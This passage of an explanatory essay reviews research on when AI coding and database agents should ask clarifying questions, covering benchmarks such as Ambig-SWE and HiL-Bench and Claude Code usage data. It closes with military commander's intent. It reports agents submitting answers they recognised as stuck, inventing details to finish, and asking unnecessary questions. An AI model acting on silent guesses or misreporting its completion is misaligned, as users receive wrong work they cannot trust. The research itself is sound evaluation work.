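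The break-even point falls as the stakes rise. If the wrong reading would destroy ten hours of work, a five-minute question is worth asking whenever the chance of error is above 0.8%. Agents should therefore ask far more readily when a mistake could do more damage, but the agents in UnderSpecBench barely did so.

An agent therefore can't decide whether to ask based on uncertainty alone. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) value a question by how much its answer is expected to reduce the entropy over the user's possible goals. If there is a 70% chance that the user means branch A and a 30% chance that they mean branch B, a question that settles which one gains 0.88 bits. The gain is the same whether deleting the wrong branch sets the user back a minute or a month. This measure can help an agent choose between two questions,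 but not decide whether either is worth the user's time.

Software tasks are a convenient way to measure how much answers help, because automated tests show whether the finished code works.

### Shortening 500 software issues

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with tests for checking a fix, and human annotators judged each one clear enough to solve.

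GPT-4o summarized every issue, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out what an agent would need to solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words. One summary describes a method failing on a certain kind of input but doesn't name the method.

The researchers compared three conditions:

- **Full:** The agent received the complete issue and the developers' discussion of it, and could not ask questions.
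- **Hidden:** The agent received only the summary and could not ask questions.
- **Interaction:** The agent received the summary and could question a simulated user.

The simulated user was another copy of GPT-4o. It had the full issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. It was instructed to answer from this material and, if the answer wasn't there, to say that it didn't have the information. For example, when an agent asked which method was failing, the simulated user named it.

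In the interaction condition, the prompt told the agent that the user had further details and required it to ask for them. Without that requirement, the models rarely asked. The results therefore show how much answers help an agent, not how often it would ask for them on its own.

| Model | Success with questions, as a share of success with the full issue | Questions per issue | Solved without asking for file locations | Solved after asking for file locations |
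|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 4.0 | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | up to 80% | 3.8 | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | up to 80% | 3.5 | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 59% | 4.6 | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 2.6 | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | not stated | 6.0 | 55.4% | 52.4% |

All six models solved significantly more issues with clarifying questions than without them, but significantly fewer than with the full issue text. Newer models have since replaced these six.

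The paper reports that asking questions improved performance by up to 74% over the hidden condition, in which agents had the same summaries but couldn't ask. This gain is proportional, so a 74% improvement would take an agent from solving 20% of the issues to solving about 35%, not 94%.

Agents could solve some of the shortened issues without help. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code at length and tried several solutions. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes supplied missing details from general knowledge; for example, it correctly guessed how a program should interpret two-digit years. The issues are also public, so the models' training data may include some of the fixes. Both effects would make questions look less valuable than they would be for private code.

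The list of files had the opposite effect. It came from the known solution, and someone reporting a bug often wouldn't know which files need changing. Most models did better on issues where they asked for file locations, although those issues may have differed in other ways. The list matters little for the two Sonnet models, which asked for file locations on only 9% to 12% of issues. DeepSeek-V2 asked for them on 31%, and on the other issues it did worse than it had with no questions.

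The models also asked different kinds of questions. The Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about things they couldn't find there, such as what exactly went wrong. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked questions straight away, including some about details they could have looked up. Llama tended to ask general questions, such as whether there were any known workarounds, and learned little from the replies.

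### Telling complete issues from incomplete ones

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether models asked for clarification when they needed it and not otherwise. They gave each agent either the full issue or the summary, chosen at random, and let it decide whether to ask anything. An agent that always asked, or never did, would be right about half the time.

The researchers tried three prompts. The neutral one told the agent to ask questions if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that success depended on having all the relevant details.

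| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Summaries with no question | Full issues with a question | Accuracy, strongest prompt | Summaries with no question | Full issues with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 44% | 8% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 81% | 0% | 76% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 97% | 0% | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 31% | 30% | 51% | 94% | 4% |
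| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 57% | 46% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models ever exceeded 80%, and Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% on the middle prompt. Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about almost everything but made DeepSeek-V2 ask less. Qwen 3 Coder, a strong coding model, never asked under any of the three prompts. The test should have been easy, because the summaries were much shorter and vaguer than the full issues.

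A missed question and an unnecessary one lower accuracy equally. In the worked example with a 30% chance of error, however, a missed question wastes 13 minutes on average and an unnecessary one wastes five. A model that asks too often can therefore be more useful to its user than a more accurate one that rarely asks, if its questions are good.

Agents that build websites also tend not to ask clarifying questions. In *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026), they usually treated incomplete instructions as complete, and they wrote extra code to make up for missing requirements.

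### A separate agent to notice gaps

A coding agent has to notice what its instructions leave out while trying to finish the task. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, split these jobs between two agents. One explores the project and edits the code, while the other monitors the record of that work for signs that the instructions are incomplete.

The pair, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 69.4% of shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the research for programmers, reports that the same model solved 54.8% of the shortened issues when it couldn't ask questions and 70.4% of the full ones. Shortening the issues therefore lowered the solve rate by 15.6 percentage points. The single agent recovered 6.4 of those points by asking, and the pair recovered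 14.6.

The pair asked about 68.8% of the issues, with an average of about three questions each. It solved 76.9% of the issues it didn't ask about, and the agent without questions solved 77.6% of them. On a set of 500 issues, that is 120 and 121 out of 156. The issues the pair didn't ask about were mostly ones where the missing details made little difference.

By the same arithmetic, the agent without questions solved about 153 (44%) of the other 344 issues, where the pair did ask questions, while the pair solved 227 (66%). This difference is a better measure of what the answers added than the overall gain, which includes the issues where nobody asked anything.

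Asking more questions didn't produce better results. With the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% of the issues, but it asked questions on 87% of them and averaged 8.7 questions. The Claude pair asked questions both at the start and midway through the work, which matters because some gaps appear only after work begins.

The comparison supports giving one agent the job of noticing gaps, but the method still misses some. *CONTRA* (2026) tested the *Ask or Assume?* method against other ways of choosing questions, using coding agents on GPT-5.5 and three other models, with a limit of five questions per task. The *Ask or Assume?* method often left out necessary questions. CONTRA's approach, which generates a wide range of questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones, had the best balance between missed and superfluous questions with all four models.

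### Which questions help

Some missing details matter more than others. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) divided the information in software issues into six kinds. They then had GPT-5 rewrite the SWE-bench Verified issues with randomly chosen kinds left out. An agent running on Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, solved 23.7% of 700 such versions, compared with 43.8% when the issues were complete.

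To estimate how much each kind of information mattered, the researchers used Shapley values. A Shapley value measures how much the predicted chance of success changes when one kind of information is added, averaged over the possible combinations of the others. The table gives each kind's share of the total and compares it with the questions that GPT-5 and Clariti asked. Clariti is a small model that the researchers trained to write clarifying questions.

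| Kind of information | Share of importance | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of Clariti's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong, such as an error message | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the fix | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the problem | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
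| Outside material, such as linked documentation | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

An error message often points to the part of the code that failed, so it can save the agent a long search. The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap and all the results come from one agent. A stronger agent might reproduce the error itself and gain less from being told about it.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. The researchers counted a question as answerable if it asked for something in the full issue that was missing from the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to ask for specific things that a user can see or copy, such as an error report or the Python version. The question "What is the middleware execution order?" was unanswerable because it asks about the program's inner workings.

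The researchers trained Clariti to ask about the more important kinds of information and to avoid questions that were generic, unanswerable or already answered in the issue. In the final test, on 250 issues, Clariti wrote its questions before the coding agent started work, and GPT-5 replied as a simulated user.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
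| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| None, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

Clariti's lead over GPT-5 is three issues out of 250, which could easily be chance. Its clearer advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions.

The paper also reports that Clariti reached 88% of the success rate achieved with full issues. The agent reached 54% of that rate without asking any questions, so the 88% figure overstates what the questions added. Shortening the issues lowered the success rate by 19.2 percentage points, and Clariti's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%.

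If each unsolved issue wastes 60 minutes of the user's time, Clariti's questions save an average of 8.6 minutes per issue, so they are worth asking if each takes the user less than about 2.9 minutes. GPT-5's questions save 7.9 minutes, but it asks more of them, so each is worth asking only if it takes less than about 1.6 minutes.

Some clarifying questions take longer to answer than others. One issue was about unwanted spaces in a PDF produced by Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. Clariti asked for screenshots, an example that showed the problem and the software versions. GPT-5 asked for a small test project and an intermediate file. It also asked whether the spaces were written in that file or added by the typesetting program, which few people reporting the problem would know.

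The evidence that unanswerable questions do active harm is weaker. When the researchers trained a version of Clariti without the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of the issues, barely more than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions had cluttered the agent's context. But 34.1% of that version's questions were answerable, about the same share as for GPT-5 nano. Since GPT-5 nano's questions raised success to 29.6%, something else about the questions must also have mattered.

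### Simulated users and real people

The main objection to these experiments is that simulated users answer more readily and completely than people do. A simulated user has the complete issue in front of it, replies at once and never loses patience, whereas a real user may be busy, misremember a detail or not yet have decided what they want. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users.

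The way researchers shorten the issues adds to the problem. They remove details from a complete issue and give them to the simulated user, so there is always something useful to find out. SWE-bench also contains issues that were vague from the start, but *Ambig-SWE* leaves them out because they have no complete version for comparison. Naturally vague issues tend to include more concrete details than the summaries, such as error messages and code, so an agent might gain less from asking about them.

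Simulated users are less helpful than real ones in that they can pass on only what is in their material, whereas a real user could run a command, take a screenshot or ask a colleague. *Asking What Matters* notes that real users may know more or less than the full issue contains.

Some evidence suggests that an overly helpful simulated user can distort results. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions during customer-service tasks, and rewarded it when the answers made the customer's true goal more predictable. They warn that if the simulated customer reveals the goal in reply to even a generic question, the model can earn the reward without learning to ask good questions. They therefore trained it with a simulated customer that gave information only in reply to specific and relevant questions.

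The resulting gain was small. Agents completed 15.4% of the tasks with no clarifying questions, 14.9% with questions from the untrained model and 17.8% with questions from the trained one. The untrained model also asked questions roughly three times as often as the trained one. These tasks differed from the software issues, and the model writing the questions was much smaller, so the stricter customer may not explain the smaller gain.

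*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) used fixed rules to decide whether a question had identified a missing detail. One programming task was to "organize" a list, and a good question would ask whether that meant sorting it and in which order. A language model judging the same questions agreed with the rules in 193 of 200 cases. This agreement shows that the rules can recognise a relevant question, but not that people would answer it as the study's simulated user does.

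A direct test would put the agents' questions to the people who wrote the issues and record how long they took to reply and how often they knew the answer. Until then, the size of the gains is uncertain, but asking can save time even if users are much less helpful than the simulated ones. In the worked example with a 30% chance of error, a five-minute question saves as much time as it takes if the user can settle the matter 28% of the time, because 0.28 × 18 minutes is about five minutes. If the chance of error is 10%, the user has to settle it at least 83% of the time.

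Slow replies can matter more than incomplete ones. If work has to stop for 20 minutes while the agent waits for the user's reply, the delay alone is longer than the 18 minutes the agent would lose on average by guessing.

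## Whether agents know when to ask

The summaries in *Ambig-SWE* were vague from the start, but people often discover that something is missing only after they begin work. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps and ask about them. Scale AI released the benchmark, usually written HiL-Bench, in April 2026.

### Gaps that surface during the work

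HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real software issues. The other half come from BIRD, where an agent answers a question by writing a query in the database language SQL. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, for a total of 1,131. Missing information accounts for 42% of the gaps, ambiguous requests for 36% and contradictions for 22%. The database tasks include these examples:

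- **Missing:** A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but gives no time limit for a quick one.
- **Ambiguous:** A question concerns "countries in the Middle East", and people disagree about which countries belong on the list.
- **Contradictory:** A question asks for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by guessing a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. Each gap had to have one correct answer, recorded only in the annotators' notes. As a check, the screening models had to solve at most 5% of the tasks without asking, and at least one model had to solve close to 90% when given the answer to every gap.

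Agents send their questions through a tool to a simulated user, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. If a question targets a planted gap, the tool returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can settle only one gap, and broad questions don't count. This user is much stricter than the one in *Ambig-SWE*, and perhaps stricter than a helpful colleague. It accepted 91% of the questions that human annotators considered relevant. At that rate, an agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only 69% of the time, unless it rephrased the rejected questions.

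To confirm that the gaps surface during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. Access made the least difference for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the task itself.

### How Ask-F1 scores an agent's questions

Trinh and colleagues score the questions separately from the finished work. Recall is the share of planted gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Precision is the share of its questions that target a planted gap. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

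Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and finds four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

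Ask-F1 penalizes a missed gap and a wasted question similarly, although their consequences can differ greatly. Suppose one agent asks three questions and resolves three of five gaps, while another asks ten and resolves all five. The first scores 75% and the second 67%. But every gap in HiL-Bench blocks a correct solution, so only the second agent can finish the task.

### Results for the first models

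Agents solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three runs (pass@3) when they had every missing detail from the start, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

| Tasks and model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, able to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
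| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

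The fall is so steep partly because an agent has to find every gap. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would find all four in 14% of runs, and at least one of three runs would succeed 36% of the time. Its actual score was 39.3%. The estimate is rough. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, which scored 17.3%, probably because the gaps in some tasks are much easier to spot than those in others.

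All four models did worse on the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that programming problems resemble patterns the models have learned, so the models fill a gap with a familiar solution. The models have no familiar substitute for a business's own definition of an "overcrowded" school, which makes a missing definition easier to detect.

### How model families failed

The GPT models rarely asked. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged one question per database task, and each task had about four gaps, so even perfect questions could have resolved at most a quarter of them. A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs and found that the GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on a wrong assumption. For example, when GPT-5.4 was asked to find mentorship badges, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, it relied on a database column that, according to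 its reference material, did not exist. A clearer request would probably not have helped in that run, because the agent already had the information it needed.

Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length and often noticed a problem without resolving it. On software tasks it asked an average of 4.7 questions, more than the number of gaps, but only about a quarter of the questions targeted a gap. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short account of the study, reports that Claude recognised it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", which are runs where an agent pursued the wrong objective or invented something in order to finish.

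The 45% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it represents nine of 20 database runs in which Claude had no tool for asking. When Claude had the tool, the count was eight of 20. Only those eight runs show Claude noticing a problem and not asking about it when it could have.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, an average of 6.6 per task, but many were too broad. Being able to ask largely stopped it from stalling, as the number of failed database runs in which it never took the crucial step, such as running the query, fell from 28 to three. Trinh and colleagues emphasise that most of its remaining tool errors were wrong actions. The share of wrong actions rose from 38% to 82% because there were far fewer stalled runs, while their number fell from 19 to 14.

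### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns rewards more likely. Each question that targeted a gap added 0.3 points to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of a run, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, from 0 to 1.

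These rewards favour asking. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 immediately and adds 0.25 to the final reward, while a question that finds nothing loses 0.1. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%, since 0.15 × 0.55 roughly equals 0.85 × 0.1. Someone whose time is valuable might want a higher threshold.

Elfeki and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested each on 30 new tasks from each domain. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on databases and 17 on software. Both precision and recall improved, so the model had not simply learned to ask more. It also completed more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on completing them. With only 30 test tasks per domain, however, each task changes the completion rate by 3.3 percentage points.

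A version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. The transfer is evidence of some general skill, but every training and test task contained at least three gaps, so the model may have learned to expect gaps and to phrase its questions narrowly. A test that included complete tasks would show whether it also refrains from asking when nothing is missing.

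### The leaderboard in December 2026

Scores have risen sharply since April. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 was first on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with a score of 79.67, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 77.33. Muse is a family of models from Meta, and Fortune (2026) covered the launch of Muse Spark in April. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

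The leaderboard ranks models by pass@3, as the results for the older GPT models show. GPT-5.4 scores 9.67 on the leaderboard, close to its pass@3 of 9% in the paper and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%. GPT-5.3 Codex scores 4.33, compared with a pass@3 of 4% and an Ask-F1 of 28%.

| Model | Pass@3 in the paper | Pass@3 on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4% | 4.33% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7% | 6.33% |
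| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 9.67% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 18.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 35.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 38.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 41.67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 39.67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 59.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 62.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 65.32% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 76.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 77.33% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | – | 79.67% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the paper but 38.33% on the leaderboard, and Scale Labs doesn't explain why. The most likely explanation is that Scale Labs reran some models under changed conditions, such as a newer version of the scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also rose by 11 to 15 points, while four other models hardly changed. Chance is unlikely to explain a 14-point rise. The new figure also isn't the model's score on database tasks alone, because 38.33% is 115 tasks out of 300 and doesn't match any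 whole number out of 150.

If so, comparing the paper's 24% with today's 79.67% overstates the progress. Within the leaderboard, the increase from Claude Opus 4.6 to Muse Wonder 1.0 is still large, at about 41 points. The takeaways beside the ranking are out of date. They still list Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%, and 9% as the highest score on software tasks.

### What the rise could mean

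Newer models probably ask better questions, but pass@3 magnifies the improvement. By the same rough calculation as before, an agent that raised its recall from 61% to 80% on tasks with four gaps would raise its pass@3 from 36% to 79%. A pass@3 of 79.67% is compatible with a single-run success rate anywhere from 27% to 80%, depending on how often repeated runs solve the same tasks.

Better programming skill also contributes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the software tasks when it had all the information, so a more skilled model could score higher while asking the same questions. Newer models might also guess some of the answers that the screening models could not. Running these newer models without the question tool would test this.

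Some models may also have seen the tasks before. Scale Labs has published 200 of the 300 tasks and keeps 100 private. Separate scores would show whether a model does better on the public tasks, but the ranking combines the two sets. Muse Wonder 1.0 solved 239 tasks. If those included all 200 public ones, it solved only 39% of the private ones, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's overall score. There is no evidence that this happened, and a model that solved public and private tasks equally often would have solved about 80 private ones.

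The prompt may matter more than either. It tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when the environment doesn't contain what they need. The leaderboard therefore measures how well agents follow an instruction to ask, which many users never give.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products to see how agents behave when the prompt doesn't tell them to ask questions. With default settings, Codex on GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 7% and Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.7 had 3%. The same models scored 29% and 27% in the HiL-Bench paper, where the prompt told them to ask. Both products have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but the agents seldom used it. In some products, the scaffold discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code.

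The researchers then added a separate tool for asking questions, detailed guidance on when and how to ask, and repeated reminders. The best settings raised Codex to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. The largest gain for Codex came from telling it that it had to ask questions or it would fail the task. This wording raised Codex's questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per run, but added only 0.9 questions per run for Claude Code.

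Claude Code responded more when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if the codebase might contain the answer. The clause makes sense in ordinary work, where the codebase often contains the answer, but in HiL-Bench the codebase never does. An instruction that improves the benchmark score could therefore annoy real users with questions the agent could have answered itself.

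GPT-5.5 went from 7% to 53% when only the wording of its instructions changed. A leaderboard score shows what an agent can do when its prompt encourages questions, but it is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a product with different instructions.

### The cost of asking during long tasks

Agents have to ask about every gap in HiL-Bench, but LHAW, also from Scale AI, includes some gaps they can fill without asking. For LHAW, Pu and colleagues sorted 285 shortened tasks by how agents did on them without help. Agents always failed on 121, succeeded in some runs on 94, and reliably worked out the missing information on 70, where a question would mostly waste the user's time.

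To see whether agents take that time into account, Pu and colleagues varied how the prompt described the user. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on a variety of software tools. One prompt described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, another described someone busy with other work but available, and a third described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. When the agent couldn't ask, its progress score, the average share of a task's checkpoints it reached, was 39.3%.

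| User described in the prompt | Questions in 300 runs | Progress score | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% | 23.3 points |
| Busy but available | 241 | 63.1% | 23.8 points |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 64.9% | 25.6 points |

The agent asked the executive less than half as many questions as it asked the supervisor, but still achieved about two-thirds of the gain. Pu and colleagues report an average gain per question of 0.13 points with the executive and 0.09 with the supervisor. Going from no description to the supervisor added 80 questions and 2.3 points, or about 0.03 points per extra question, which is much less than either average.

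Claude also asked more where it needed to. It averaged 0.99 questions per run when the missing information was essential and the supervisor was waiting, and 0.22 when it could infer the information and the user was the executive. These are the two extremes, so the difference reflects both the task and the prompt. Still, Claude seems to have responded more to how disruptive an interruption would be than the agents in UnderSpecBench did to potential damage, perhaps because the prompt described the disruption outright.

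The model that asked more often gained more from asking on some kinds of work but not on others. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but both gained 32 points in pass@3 from asking. On SWE-Bench Pro's software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%. Like the models in HiL-Bench, Claude seems to have noticed missing information less readily in coding tasks.

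A language model reviewed the MCP-Atlas runs and judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs where it asked anything, compared with 22% for Claude. The most common fault across all the models was packing several questions into one.

Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and lost trust as drawbacks of asking a question, but they did not quantify any of them. The busy executive was only described in a sentence of the prompt, so no real user was delayed. Their results show how agents respond to being told that questions are burdensome, but not which of the four patterns would suit a real user best.

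### How often Claude Code asks in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 in which people used Claude Code for their own work. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The software company Cosmic puts the rate on the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Users interrupted Claude in 7.1% of those turns.

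Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of its own stops by reason. Claude had most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying vague or incomplete requests (13%). Requests for passwords or access made up 12%, and requests for approval 11%. Some choices between approaches probably also arose because the user had left the purpose open, so the 13% likely underestimates how often underspecified goals led to a question.

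These figures show how often Claude asks, but give little evidence of whether it asks at the right time. Nobody deliberately left gaps in the instructions for these sessions, so nobody knows how many Claude missed, and recall can't be calculated. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it asks.

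The reasons users gave for interrupting offer some indirect evidence of missed questions. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Claude could have asked first in some of those cases, but in others it may have made a mistake. In another 5%, the user changed the requirements partway through, which no earlier question could have prevented.

An agent's failure to ask matters more when users don't check each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching. But an interruption comes after Claude has started to act, and if it misread the goal, it may already have changed something.

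## Commander's intent and the test in four US Army battalions

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, the British commander Lord Raglan ordered his cavalry to advance and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". Raglan was watching the Battle of Balaclava from high ground and could see Russian troops on a nearby ridge, apparently about to remove British guns they had captured that morning. Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley below, couldn't see those guns and asked which ones the order meant. Captain Nolan, who had delivered it, waved his arm angrily in reply. Lucan took this to mean a Russian battery at the far end of the valley and sent the Light Brigade to attack it. The brigade came under fire from the front and both sides, and more than 100 of its roughly 670 men died.

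The order left its target unclear. The same kind of gap most often led coding agents to change the wrong object. From where Raglan stood, "the guns" probably seemed to need no further description. He later argued that Lucan should have read the order together with an earlier one, which told the cavalry to take any opportunity to recover the heights.

The order stated its purpose, which was to stop the enemy from carrying away guns. But the battery at the end of the valley, which Lucan chose to attack, was in position and ready to fire. He had doubts about the attack but went ahead with it. A stated purpose helps only if subordinates use it to check their reading of an order and feel free to act on what they find. Modern armies try to teach both through commander's intent.

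### What a statement of intent contains

In US Army doctrine, commander's intent is one paragraph in a longer order. Commanders can choose its format, but it usually covers the operation's purpose, key tasks and end state. The purpose explains how the operation supports the plans of the next commander up. Key tasks are things the force as a whole must do, such as hold a particular hill. The end state describes the conditions that should exist when the operation ends, including the enemy's position and the situation of civilians.

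Suppose a company's tasks are to seize a bridge by six in the morning, set up two checkpoints on the road and report every hour. The commander's intent behind these tasks might be to get a supply column across the river by noon, with no enemy left in range of the crossing. If the company finds the bridge destroyed, the tasks are useless, but a captain who knows the intent can look for a place to ford the river.

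According to doctrine, a statement of intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Soldiers two levels below the commander should be able to remember it without the written order, because they may need it when they have no time to read. Statements also tend to get long because they describe how the fight should go, and subordinates must then carry out each added step to satisfy the commander.

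Commanders often ignore this advice. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, collected 97 statements of intent that ranged from 21 to 484 words. During an exercise at the Army's training centre in the California desert, one brigade commander was proud of his statement of more than 200 words, most of which told each unit where to go and what to do. When a battalion commander later asked what his unit's mission really was, the brigade commander replied, in effect, that if the battalion failed, another unit could not get through. His reply gave the reason for the task in one sentence, which the written statement had not done.

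Subordinates are supposed to follow their orders, even if they dislike the plan, until the orders no longer suit the situation. Then, if they have time, they should contact the commander and propose a new course of action. If they can't reach the commander, or would miss an opportunity by waiting, they should act within the intent and report afterwards. Before departing from the plan, they have to consider whether the action furthers the intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation. Whether they should ask first, like whether an AI agent should ask a clarifying question, depends on how much harm a delay would do as well as how likely a mistake is.

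How much freedom subordinates get also depends on the operation. Landing troops by helicopter requires precise timing between units, so commanders control it closely. Pursuing a retreating enemy requires less coordination and offers more opportunities that only the people on the spot can see, so commanders leave more decisions to them.

### From Prussian orders to American field manuals

The idea comes from the Prussian army, which developed Auftragstaktik, or mission-type orders, after fighting Napoleon. Its best-known advocate was Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. He believed no plan could be relied on beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to order only what was essential and leave tactical details to the officers on the spot. Those officers had to understand the purpose of an order so that they could still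 pursue it when conditions forced them to act differently.

*Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) retells the story of a Prussian major who made a tactical error by following his superior's directions. The major explained to Prince Frederick Charles that he had been trained to treat a superior's order as if the king had issued it. The prince replied that the king had made him a major because he expected him to know when not to obey.

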